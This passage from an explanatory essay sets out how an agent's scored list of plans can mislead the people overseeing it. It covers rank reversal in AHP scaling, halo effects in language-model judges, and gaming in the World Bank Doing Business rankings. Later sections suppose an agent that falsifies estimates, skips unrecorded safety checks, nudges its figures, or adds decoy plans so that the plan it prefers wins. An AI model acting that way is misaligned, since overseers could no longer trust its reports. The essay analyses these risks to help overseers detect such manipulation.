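The longest argument about rank reversal concerns the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Some of the language-model systems described earlier use it. A person compares the criteria two at a time and rates how many times more important one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. A standard calculation turns these ratios into weights that add up to one. The person then compares the options in the same way on each criterion, and the scores on each criterion also add up to one. If one of two options is three times as good as the other, they score 0.75 and 0.25. Each option's total is the weighted sum of its scores.

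Belton and Gear showed in 1983 that adding a copy of an existing option can reverse a ranking made this way. *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks* (Ishizaka and Siraj, 2020) gives a version that starts from ordinary scores on three equally important criteria.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total without the copy | Total with the copy |
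|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 | | 0.29 |

To get the totals, divide each score by the sum of its column and average the results:

option 1 without the copy = (1/11 + 9/11 + 8/18) / 3 = 0.45

option 2 without the copy = (9/11 + 1/11 + 9/18) / 3 = 0.47

option 1 with the copy = (1/20 + 9/12 + 8/27) / 3 = 0.37

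option 2 with the copy = (9/20 + 1/12 + 9/27) / 3 = 0.29

The copy nearly doubles the column's sum for criterion 1, where option 2 is strong, and so nearly halves option 2's share. Because the copy adds only one point to the sum for criterion 2, where option 1 is strong, option 1 loses much less. Option 1 therefore takes the lead, although no one's judgments have changed.

Adding an option that isn't a copy of an existing one can also change the order of the others. *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (Schoner, 1991) gives an example in which options A and B tie at 0.5 each. Adding a third option, worse than B on one criterion and equal to it on the other, puts A ahead of B by 23/60 to 21/60.

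Rescaling can even make the best option lose. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (Wedley and Wijnmalen, 2004) starts with two options that score 0.477 and 0.523, then adds a third that is very strong on one criterion. After the usual rescaling, the three score 0.346, 0.321 and 0.333, so the first option wins. If the original two keep their scores and the third is measured on the same scale, the third wins with 0.684.

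### The dispute between Dyer and Saaty

In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) called the method's rankings "arbitrary" and focused on the assumption that people can set the weights on criteria independently of the options. Schoner's example of two houses shows why this assumption is a problem. The first house has a location worth 20 and a size worth 5, and the second has a location worth 4 and a size worth 10. Location contributes four times as much value as size in the first house, but size contributes 2.5 times as much as location in the second. Which criterion matters more therefore depends on the house. In the AHP, a criterion's weight applies to the total of all the options' values on that criterion, and every new option changes that total.

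Saaty (1990), in *An Exposition of the AHP*, and Harker and Vargas (1990), in *Reply to "Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process" by J. S. Dyer*, replied in the same issue of the journal. One objection was that the fourth option in Belton and Gear's example is an exact copy. Dyer answered with a near copy, as Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*. If the near copy scores 8, 1 and 8, the totals are 0.37, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.27, and option 1 still moves into first place.

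Peng and colleagues object instead that the example needs a ratio of 9 to 8, which the method's scale of whole numbers and their reciprocals doesn't allow. When they round that ratio to 1, options 1 and 2 tie before the copy is added, so they argue that the copy causes no reversal. But the copy still puts option 1 ahead by 0.374 to 0.284, and an overseer should be almost as worried about a duplicate that breaks a tie as about one that reverses the order.

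The defenders' main argument is that a new option can rightly change what people prefer. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, repeat a well-known example in which a woman choosing between two hats leans toward the first. When the clerk finds an identical copy of it, she buys the second hat because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same one.

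This change of mind is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the rescaling. Saaty's *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* includes rareness as a criterion in its calculation for the hats. The two hats are equally rare at first, and after the clerk finds the duplicate, the other hat is rated six times as good on rareness. That change in judgement would reverse the order on fixed scales too. Schoner similarly argues that if scarcity matters, it should be a separate criterion. Saaty and colleagues object that each option's score would then depend on the other options, while the usual methods assume independence. But an overseer can check a dependence much more easily in a labelled column than inside the arithmetic.

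Saaty also describes a company where Jack is preferred to Susan only because he has computer skills. The company then hires John, who has them too, and Susan becomes the preferred employee. The order reverses because John now does some of the work that made Jack valuable. But an agent that only lists plan C hasn't carried it out, so plan C can't provide any of what plan A or B would.

Another of Saaty's arguments comes from marketing. Shoppers may choose a $150 product over a $300 one until a similar product at $1,000 makes $300 look reasonable. But Saaty's calculation gives the opposite result. Product A has much better quality than product B but a higher price, and scores 0.542 to B's 0.458. Adding a third product with A's quality at a less attractive price should help A, as in the marketing example, but it puts B ahead by 0.379 to 0.338. Saaty presents the calculation as an account of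 "phantom" products, which make A look overpriced, but he describes phantoms as unavailable and slightly cheaper than the existing product. In any case, an overseer has no reason to want a scoring rule that imitates the effect of decoys on shoppers.

The defenders are right that a bad option can carry useful information. *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies* (Zalkind, 2008) discusses Luce and Raiffa's example of a diner who orders salmon in an unfamiliar restaurant because the steak might be badly cooked. The waiter then mentions that snails and frogs' legs are also available. The diner hates both, but usually only good restaurants serve them, so he switches to steak. Similarly, an agent might list a plan with 89% recoverability because it has discovered that one of the disks is failing, which could be a good reason to reconsider plan B.

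Zalkind considers a reversal justified when the new option leads people to revise an earlier judgement, and unjustified when the method reverses the order even though people had the chance to revise their judgements and changed none. This distinction suits a score record. If the failing disk lowers plan B's recoverability from 97% to 93%, a reviewer can see the new estimate and ask for the evidence. When adding plan C reverses the order on local scales, the reviewer has no changed estimate or weight to question.

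Dyer's criticism therefore matters more to an overseer, because someone who approves the weights hasn't approved a stable set of trade-offs if the list of plans can change what the weights mean. This doesn't mean that every such ranking is wrong. Saaty and colleagues report that different versions of the AHP and utility functions usually rank options in the same order, except when some options are copies or near copies of others. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that reversal doesn't invalidate the method but makes it necessary to identify where it is suitable. The method seems poorly suited to an agent's list of plans, which can easily contain several versions of the same idea.

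### The ideal mode and a losing bid

Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the best score on its criterion instead of by the sum. In their example, option 2 then leads option 1 by 0.70 to 0.67, with or without the copy. Saaty later adopted their method as the "ideal mode" of the AHP, alongside the original "distributive mode". Ishizaka and Siraj repeat guidance to use the ideal mode when options may be added or removed and should not affect one another, which is the case for most agents' lists of plans.

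The order of the existing plans is guaranteed only while the best score on each criterion stays the same. Some public tenders score price in much the same way. The cheapest bid gets full marks, and every other bid gets a fraction of those marks equal to the lowest price divided by its own price. In a hypothetical tender with 60 points for price and 40 for quality, bids X and Y are close until a third firm submits bid Z.

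| Bid | Price | Quality points | Total without Z | Total with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | €1,000,000 | 25 | 60 + 25 = 85 | 48 + 25 = 73 |
| Y | €1,250,000 | 36 | 48 + 36 = 84 | 38.4 + 36 = 74.4 |
| Z | €800,000 | 10 | | 60 + 10 = 70 |

Bid Z comes last, but it makes Y win instead of X, and the buyer pays €250,000 more. Z's low price cuts X's lead over Y on price from 12 points to 9.6, while Y's lead over X on quality stays at 11. If the buyer later disqualifies Z and recalculates the scores, X wins again.

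The buyer could avoid this by publishing the price scale in advance. If €500,000 earned 60 points and €2,000,000 earned none, Y would beat X by 66 to 65 whether or not Z took part. Different end points could put X ahead, but no other bid could change the order of X and Y.

The main ways of scaling are vulnerable to different kinds of new plan:

| Way of scaling | Each score depends on | A new plan can reverse the others if |
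|---|---|---|
| Local scale | The worst and best listed plans | It is the new worst or best on some criterion |
| AHP, distributive mode | The sum over all listed plans | It changes the sums in different proportions, as even a copy usually does |
| AHP, ideal mode | The best listed plan | It is the new best on some criterion |
| Fixed scale | End points set in advance | It leads someone to change an estimate, a weight or the criteria |

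### Contradictory comparisons

Pairwise comparisons can also cause reversals when they contradict each other, even with a single criterion. In an example from Ishizaka and Siraj, a person judges option b twice as good as option a and equal to option e. Option a should then be half as good as e, but the person rates it four times as good. Without e, b leads a by 0.421 to 0.344. When e is added to the other four options, a leads b by 0.341 to 0.313.

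The table had passed the usual consistency test, with a ratio of 0.07 against a limit of 0.10, because the test measures average inconsistency and can miss a severe contradiction between a few options. *CritLens* found that language models often fail even that test. Ishizaka and Siraj propose checking each comparison as it is made and questioning any that conflicts with earlier ones. Software could check an agent's comparisons this way and ask it to reconsider those that conflict.

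The number assigned to a preference can also change the ranking. Astronauts compared 20 possible features of NASA's planned Gateway lunar station in pairs, saying only which feature was more important or that the two were tied. NASA's procedure treated "more important" as twice as important, a ratio of 2. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) recalculated the ranking for six of the features with other ratios. Trash removal ranked above a room table at ratios of 2 and 3, but below it at ratios of 4 and higher.

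Any design that uses a model to pick the more important criterion and then assigns a fixed ratio could have the same problem. Mazurek and Calvo prove that replacing the AHP's usual calculation with the geometric mean of each row prevents this kind of reversal. In the NASA example, the geometric mean gives the two features equal weight at every ratio. It does not solve the problem of local scales.

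### When the agent writes the list

An agent that can add plans to a locally scaled list can change which plan wins without giving any false numbers. It can do this even if the overseer set the weights, code picks the plan with the highest total, and a monitoring service later confirms every estimate. A reviewer who checks each entry in the table will find no mistake, because the problem is that plan C is on the list.

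An added plan can reverse the order of the others without any deliberate gaming. If the overseer requires at least three plans, an agent with only two good ideas may add a poor one to make up the number. It may also list a direct switch on Tuesday, another on Wednesday and a third with a slightly different tool. Under the distributive mode, these near copies would usually lower one another's scores. In Schoner's everyday example, someone prefers tennis to golf, adds hiking with the same ratings as tennis, and ends up choosing golf.

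With local scales, the timing of a veto can also change which plan wins. Suppose the overseer requires at least 95% recoverability. Plan A wins by 0.60 to 0.40 if the code rejects plan C before calculating the scales, but plan B wins by 0.88 to 0.60 if the code rejects plan C afterwards. The rule and the plans are the same in both cases, so the record should state the order of these steps.

Comparisons over time also become unreliable. Adding plan C to the list raises plan B's total from 0.40 to 0.88, although plan B hasn't improved. An overseer comparing totals from March and June could mistake a change in the list for a change in the plans' quality.

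Fixed scales are the simplest solution. Another, suggested by Wedley and Wijnmalen's analysis, is to adjust the weights whenever the scaling changes, as with the narrowed recoverability scale. With plan C added, the weights become 0.882, 0.074 and 0.044, and plan A still leads by 0.882 to 0.824. But the reviewer then has to understand a new set of weights every time the agent adds a plan outside the current range.

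Another possibility is to compare every plan with a reference plan. Schoner describes a method that gives one chosen option a score of 1 on every criterion and measures the others against it. Ishizaka and Siraj point out that the ranking can still change if someone removes that option. An overseer could prevent this by supplying the reference plan, such as the organisation's standard procedure for moving a database, and not letting the agent delete or edit it.

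Multiplying scores instead of adding them also keeps the order of the plans the same when every score on a criterion is multiplied or divided by the same number. But it favours balanced options, sometimes too strongly. In Ishizaka and Siraj's example, for someone who likes apples and pears equally, five apples and four pears would score 20, while fifteen apples and one pear would score only 15. Multiplication also would not fix the local scales in the database example, because moving their lower end points does more than multiply the scores by the same number.

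### Removing each plan in turn

A reviewer can test for rank reversal by removing one plan at a time and running the ranking again. If the record holds the original estimates, code can do this without consulting the agent. On local scales, the database example gives these totals, with a score of 0 for both plans wherever they tie:

| Plan removed | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
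| None | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0 | B, A, C |
| A | | 1.00 | 0 | B, C |
| B | 0.60 | | 0 | A, C |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | | A, B |

Removing plan C reverses the order of plans A and B, so their order depended on a plan nobody would choose. This doesn't show that the order without plan C is right, because with only two plans, a local scale treats any difference as the full distance from worst to best. To decide which order is right, the reviewer needs to ask whether two percentage points of recoverability are worth 40 minutes of downtime and $200.

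Removing plans one at a time can miss a reversal when two plans have the same effect. If the agent lists two plans with 89% recoverability, the scale stays the same when either one is removed, because the other is still there, and plan B stays ahead. Ranking each pair of plans separately from the rest would catch this. Six plans make only 15 pairs, which a computer can easily rank.

On fixed scales, removing plan C and recalculating the scores from stored estimates should never change the order of the remaining plans. If it does, the scoring program's results depend on which plans are listed, even if this isn't documented. But this check can't show whether plan C influenced the agent's estimates. To test that, the overseer has to ask the agent to score plans A and B again in a fresh conversation without plan C. Repeating the scoring several times with and without plan C would show how much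 the estimates vary from run to run.

If the estimates do change, the overseer can tell the agent, in the original conversation, that plan C is no longer available and ask for new scores. Schoner's distinction between justified and unjustified reversals suggests this test. A justified reversal survives the withdrawal of the new option, because the information it brought remains. The diner would still want the steak if the waiter came back to say that the frogs' legs had sold out. If plan B's estimates go back to what they were without plan C, its presence on the list was probably affecting them. If they don't, plan C may have brought real information, such as the failing disk, or the agent might just be repeating its earlier numbers. The reviewer can ask the agent for that information, and should look for evidence of the disk before accepting the new order.

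## Do scores on separate criteria carry separate information?

A plan's score on one criterion can affect its scores on the others, just as adding a plan can change the scores of other plans. Through the halo effect, an overall impression of a plan influences all its scores, which can make the overseer's weights useless. If one plan gets 0.8 on each of three criteria and another gets 0.7 on each, their totals are 0.8 and 0.7 under any weights that add up to 1.

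The halo effect, in which an overall impression of a plan influences its scores on separate criteria, can affect a score most when the score is a direct judgement, such as 0.7 for ease of undoing the move. When code calculates the score from an estimate in minutes or dollars, the overall impression can affect the score only by changing the estimate, which the overseer can later compare with what happened.

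### Removing quality and severity first

Scores that rise and fall together don't prove halo, because a good plan may really be good in several ways. A carefully prepared data migration may lose fewer records and also finish sooner. Halo could also be present when scores look independent. Plans on an agent's list often trade one criterion against another, so accurate scores would be negatively correlated, and halo could cancel out that correlation.

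Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, dealt with this problem in an audit of 12 language models that marked essays. The method comes from educational testing, and it starts with a statistical model of every mark:

log-odds of a mark at level k rather than k − 1 = essay quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − run effect − difficulty of reaching level k

The run effect accounts for differences between repeated markings. The fitted model gives an expected mark for each essay, judge and criterion. The residual is the actual mark minus the expected mark. Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different criteria.

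As a simplified example, suppose a panel of judges rates the overall quality of plan P at 0.80 and plan Q at 0.70, and one judge usually scores 0.10 lower than the panel. If the criteria are equally difficult, that judge should give plan P about 0.70 and plan Q about 0.60.

| Plan | Expected score | Recoverability score | Residual | Downtime score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.76 | +0.06 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
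| Q | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.07 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

This judge scores plan P too high on both criteria and plan Q too low on both. If the same pattern appeared across many plans, the two sets of scores would partly reflect a single opinion of each plan.

The method estimates quality from the judges' own pooled scores, so it cannot detect a mistaken impression that all the judges share. If every judge on the panel has the same inflated impression of plan P, that impression raises the estimate of P's quality and does not appear in the residuals.

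### The audit of model judges

Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any data. The main material was 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has five marking criteria. Each model marked every essay three times, giving all five marks in one reply. Residual halo averaged .264 and ranged from .15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to .49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Without the correction for quality and severity, the judges' correlations ranged from .48 to .79, so treating those as halo would have greatly overestimated it.

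Sunkavalli applied the same calculation to trained human raters' scores on two sets of English essays. The raters' residual halo was between zero and .07 on one set and .26 on the other. The models' average exceeded the pooled human figure by just enough to meet the rule Sunkavalli had set in advance.

That comparison used different essays, criteria and languages for models and humans, so Sunkavalli later had the models mark the English essays too. The result reversed when a single statistical model covered both kinds of rater, with the median model showing less residual halo than either human. The median model had .19 on one set of essays and .37 on the other, while the two humans had .36 and .47 on the first and .53 and .59 on the second. Sunkavalli treats this check as the better estimate but considers the question unresolved. The human figures rose sharply from the first analysis to the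 second, although the humans' marks had not changed. One likely reason is that 11 models dominated the new estimate of quality, so any impression the two humans shared now counted as halo.

Although all of this concerns essays, the large differences between models and the risk of asking for every score in one reply probably carry over to plans. The size of the effect may differ. Criteria for essays overlap and depend heavily on taste, whereas an agent can often find evidence about a plan's cost or downtime. On the other hand, the judges in the audit had no stake in the essays, while an agent scoring its own plans may already prefer one. Current agents also usually reason before scoring, but the replies in the audit were too short for that.

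### One criterion at a time or the whole list

One way to reduce halo is to ask for each score separately. In an exploratory test added after the main study, Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper models on 125 of the Brazilian essays. Median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and it fell for five of the six models.

Other experiments confirm that scores given together affect one another, though not always by becoming more alike. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a model's verdicts when it judges each criterion separately with its verdicts when it judges the full list together. On medical conversations with up to ten yes-or-no criteria, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but all its verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. On a task with three criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, all three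 scores matched 41% of the time. Random variation explains little of this, since the models gave the same results at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a request.

The order of the criteria also affects scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), researchers reordered the criteria for judging stories and summaries and found that position affected the score for 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. Longer lists may add to the problem. A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, reports the argument that every extra criterion creates more ways for criteria to interfere with one another.

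Training can reduce the interference. The researchers who compared single and joint verdicts trained models to reason about each criterion in a list as they would if it were alone. On scientific questions, the share of answers for which all of Qwen3-8B's joint scores matched its separate ones rose from 22% to 59%, but Qwen3-32B did not improve on the medical conversations. Because the training uses the model's separate verdicts as the standard, it makes the model more consistent but does not make those verdicts more correct.

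The best evidence on accuracy comes from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They had three language models give 5,003 verdicts on 1,021 texts, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers, and compared the verdicts with human labels. Each model judged all the texts twice, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with one request per text.

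| Judge | Cost, separate requests | Cost, whole list at once | Verdicts that differed between the methods | Verdicts that changed when a sample of whole lists was run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Scoring each criterion in a separate request took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. A model has to write its reasoning and verdict for every criterion either way, and providers charge less for the instructions that each request repeats.

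Judging each criterion in a separate request cost more but was not more accurate overall. The two methods were similarly accurate in 16 of 27 comparisons, and seven comparisons were inconclusive. On essays by language learners, judging the whole list at once was more accurate by about six percentage points for both Luna and Gemini. Separate requests were more accurate by 5.3 points for Luna on answers to long-form questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on assistant replies, though the evidence for these two differences is weaker.

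Rao and Callison-Burch did not measure halo, so their result doesn't contradict Sunkavalli's. Two judges can make the same number of mistakes, one at random and the other always in favour of the same texts. The second pattern is worse for a score record because the errors add up in the total instead of partly cancelling out.

### When the wording predicts the verdict

A score may also carry little information because it depends mostly on the criterion's wording and barely on the plan. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict a model judge's verdicts on medical answers from the text of the criteria alone. Its predictions were better than chance.

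This could be harmless, since almost every medical answer will satisfy a criterion such as "is polite" and anyone could predict that verdict. To check, Bagaria and colleagues wrote pairs of answers, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

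These alarming figures come from a weak judge, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the paired answers and reversed criteria, so some pairs may not have been true opposites. The researchers checked the pairs by hand but acknowledge that ambiguous criteria and badly constructed answers may explain some of the failures. A current agent would probably do much better.

An overseer can apply the same test to an agent's plan by deleting the rollback steps and asking for a new score on ease of undoing. If the score hardly changes, it depends more on the criterion's wording than on the plan. If the wording adds the same amount to every plan's score, the ranking stays the same, but a bad plan could score high enough to avoid a veto.

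### Judges that make the same mistakes

An overseer who suspects that the agent's own scores share a bias might ask another model to score the plans. Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that agreement between the two models would be weak evidence. On all seven sets of texts with graded criteria, the model judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

The researchers also looked at mistakes by Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns probabilities without a written explanation. They took its 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets and checked what the three language models had answered. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the models had erred independently. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8%. The language models also repeated 86.5% of the confident errors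 made by a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, compared with 47.9% expected if their errors were independent.

Some of these errors may be due to the labels. Most of Jev's confident errors were on items where the human raters had disagreed among themselves, and the raters may have followed conventions that the judges never saw. Even so, taking the median verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than using the best one alone. A panel of models also can't reveal a halo that all its members share, for the same reason that the residual method misses it.

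### How people favour the option in the lead

The scores in a record can also shift to favour the plan that is ahead. Psychologists have found that people who are still deciding interpret new evidence as favouring the leading option (predecisional distortion) or change their ratings to fit the emerging choice (coherence shifts).

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, tested this on 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students imagined that they were about to graduate. Before seeing any job offers, they rated features a job might have, such as a short commute or a low salary, from −5 to +5, and also rated how important commute, office, holidays and salary were to them.

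They then read about offers from two department store chains. Splendor offered an 18-minute commute and a private office, but paid $600 less than the industry average of $40,000 and gave little holiday. Bonnie's Best paid $40,800 and gave more holiday, but the commute took 35 minutes and the office was a cubicle. The students were also told to hold off deciding, because a corporation might buy one of the chains and cancel its new jobs. While they waited, they rated the same features and their importance again, and only then said which offer they were leaning toward. Finally, they learned that the purchase would not happen, chose a job, and rated everything a third time.

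The researchers multiplied each feature's rating by its importance and combined the results into one score, in which higher numbers favour Splendor. They left out four students who changed their minds.

| Students who chose | Before seeing the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie's Best | −.11 | −.23 | −.27 |
| Splendor | .07 | .08 | .11 |

Among students who chose Bonnie's Best, most of the shift came before they committed to a choice. Those who chose Splendor shifted less, and their change before the choice was not statistically reliable. Ratings of different features also began to move together with the choice. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of answers goes together, rose from −.58 to .13 and then .28. Students who favoured Splendor came to like both a short commute and a private office more, though the two have little to do with each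 other.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers gave one of the chains a lively location with good shops. The location swayed most students' choices, and their ratings of the other features shifted to match. A single strong criterion can therefore change scores on criteria that have no logical connection to it.

Random variation in ratings can make studies like these show a shift when no one's opinion has changed. If someone's first rating of an option happens to be lower than their usual opinion of it, they may well choose that option anyway and rate it higher the next time. Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, describe a control in which people rate the options twice before choosing. A shift appears in the control group too, but several studies have found a larger one when the choice comes between the two ratings. The job experiment had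 no such control, so chance may account for part of its result.

In Lee and Holyoak's experiments, people rated snacks for pleasure and nutrition before and after choosing between them. Ratings of both qualities shifted in favor of the chosen snack, and shifted more when the choice was harder. Tasks that involved no choice, such as judging how similar two snacks were, produced the same pattern.

### The same question for language models

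No published study seems to have repeated this experiment on language models, with ratings collected before the options appear, during deliberation and after the choice. Two related studies examine models that have already given an answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models answered two-choice questions, such as ones about the latitude of cities, and later had a chance to reconsider. They became more confident in their first answer when they could see it. The effect shrank or disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model.

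*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) uses a format closer to a score table. Its prompts tell a model which of two options won and ask it to assess individual features of the winner or the loser without letting the outcome influence the assessment. But these ratings come after a choice, and an agent's scores may already have shifted before it chooses.

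The missing experiment would be easier to run on an agent than on students. A researcher could ask the agent to score 20 minutes of downtime before it has seen any plans, and again after it has read them but before it has chosen one. Fresh copies of the same model, which have no memory of earlier answers, could supply the control ratings. To imitate the lively location, the researcher could add a discount that makes the direct switch free. The discount should raise the score for cost and leave the score for recoverability unchanged.

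### What the remedies cost and leave unsolved

Scoring each criterion in a separate request has the best evidence behind it, and it costs less than twice as much as scoring the whole list at once. In Sunkavalli's test it still left about half of the halo, probably because the model reads the whole plan each time and can form the same overall impression again. The overseer could show the model only the passages that bear on the criterion, such as the timetable when scoring downtime, but someone would have to choose them, and a risk described elsewhere in the plan might go unnoticed. Separate scoring also hides real connections between criteria. For example, if a longer outage would mean paying staff overtime, the cost score should depend on the downtime.

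A scorer in a fresh conversation can't see the agent's earlier scores or stated preference. It also doesn't know what the agent has learned on the job, such as the failing disk, unless someone passes it on. If the agent writes a summary for the scorer, the summary could also convey the agent's preference.

Using a different model as the judge removes the agent's bias toward its own answer, but not the mistakes the models share. It also changes how harshly plans are marked. Sunkavalli's judges differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 in the average mark they gave the same essays, and replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points. A constant difference doesn't affect the order of plans if one judge scores them all, but it can decide which plans are vetoed. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human marks but failed under the harshest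 of the cheap models. Adjusting that model's marks using 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, though 16% now passed when they should have failed. An overseer would need a similar set of plans scored by people, and would have to check the adjustment whenever the provider updated the model.

Requiring scores before any choice takes almost no extra work, since it only changes the order of the steps, and a system can enforce it by locking the scores before the agent selects a plan. But this rule can't stop the agent from forming a preference earlier. The students who chose Bonnie's Best had shifted their ratings before they committed to a job, and an agent may have a favourite by the time it finishes writing the plans. It might describe that plan in detail and the alternatives in a sentence each, so that even a separate scorer would prefer the agent's favourite.

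An overseer can combine the remedies, then check for halo by changing one fact in a plan and scoring it again. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges changed 7% to 14% of their verdicts even when nothing had changed, so the overseer has to score both versions several times before attributing a difference to halo.

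## What happens when the scores become a target?

The halo effect can distort scores even when nobody gains from a high one. Once high scores bring approval, money or prestige, people and AI systems also have a reason to raise them. In the database example, an agent could improve plan B, the direct switch, by preparing the new server in advance, which cuts the downtime from 20 minutes to 10. It could instead save those 10 minutes by skipping a security check that the record doesn't cover. Or it could change nothing and falsely write 10 minutes in the table. The downtime score rises from 0.833 to 0.917 in all three cases.

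Public bodies have used scorecards for decades, and two well-documented cases include all three responses.

### Arguable changes to a country's score

Doing Business was an annual World Bank report that ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a small or medium-sized firm. In 2019 it covered 190 countries and condensed about 490,000 data points into 41 indicators, according to the World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020).

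Governments wanted to climb the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking. According to an outside review by Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), some may have carried out useful reforms to do so. Others reportedly made easy changes to minor technical rules, or put pressure on Bank staff and on the lawyers and accountants who supplied the data. The index also measured rules as if firms obeyed every law, including those they often ignore, so a government could raise its score by rewriting a rule nobody enforced.

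Evidence of real improvement is limited. The Bank cited published research for nine of 11 indicators, but most of it showed only that countries with better scores also had better outcomes. Just one of the cited papers examined whether outcomes improved when scores did.

Members of the Doing Business team reported in 2020 that some of the data was false, and the Bank hired lawyers to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, reconstructed what happened to China's score. China had ranked 78th the year before, and the final draft of the 2018 edition put it 85th. Its score had improved, but less than the scores of similarly ranked countries. The Bank was negotiating a capital increase at the time and expected China to play a key role.

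Staff first considered changing the method. Adding Hong Kong's data would have moved China up to 70th, but the Bank's leaders rejected that for political reasons. Using the better result of Beijing and Shanghai, instead of an average, would have raised other countries too. A small group then looked for individual data points where there was some "reasonable question" about the right value and a change would do little damage elsewhere. They changed three, which raised China's score by nearly a point and returned the country to 78th place.

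The investigators concluded that the pressure came from senior staff in the president's office and from the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship 'doing business' report after investigation*.

Each of the three changes was easy to defend on its own, so a reviewer who checked them separately might have accepted them all. One, for example, gave China more credit for a lending law whose effect experts disputed. The manipulation was in looking for changes after seeing China's rank and keeping only those that raised it.

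An agent could do the same with the database table. Suppose it prefers plan A, the staged copy, which scores 0.809 to plan B's 0.910. If the agent estimates plan A's downtime at 40 minutes instead of 60, plan B's downtime at 35 minutes instead of 20, and plan B's cost at $400 instead of $200, plan A scores 0.851 and plan B scores 0.849. A reviewer might find each of those estimates plausible.

A draft of the World Bank's Doing Business 2020 report listed Jordan as the most improved country and Saudi Arabia as the second. A senior official wanted Jordan moved down. A staff member went to Jordan and found its data correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score to move it past Jordan. The Bank had an interest in the result because it was selling Saudi Arabia advice on some of the topics that the report scored.

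The same official distrusted Azerbaijan's government and ordered the team to leave out three of its reforms. The official also brought forward a change in the scoring method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score, and defended both decisions on grounds of accuracy. Staff objected that the Bank never announced and applied a new method in the same year, but none could produce a written rule against it. Fixing the criteria and weights before anyone sees the plans prevents such changes, whether or not the person making them is sincere.

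The auditors interviewed 15 team members, of whom nine reported pressure to manipulate data and eight said they had done so. The team made 112 changes to three editions after circulating the drafts within the Bank, and nine of these changes lacked a sufficiently documented reason. These nine were the irregularities that staff later reported. Five of them had passed the team's full three-stage review, so the lack of a documented reason was a better sign of irregularity than the lack of a review sign-off. Eleven people could also unlock submitted data without the system recording it.

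The World Bank (2021) then discontinued the report. Alfaro and colleagues had recommended publishing the indicators without an overall ranking, because the weights were arbitrary and the ranking encouraged interference. Dropping the total from an agent's score record would similarly remove the most obvious target, but someone would then have to weigh the criteria without a total.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

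From 2001, the Department of Health rated each public health care organisation in England from zero to three stars. The rating summarised about 50 kinds of targets, including waiting times. Managers of poorly rated organisations could lose their jobs, while successful organisations gained more freedom. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compare the system to a mild version of Soviet production targets.

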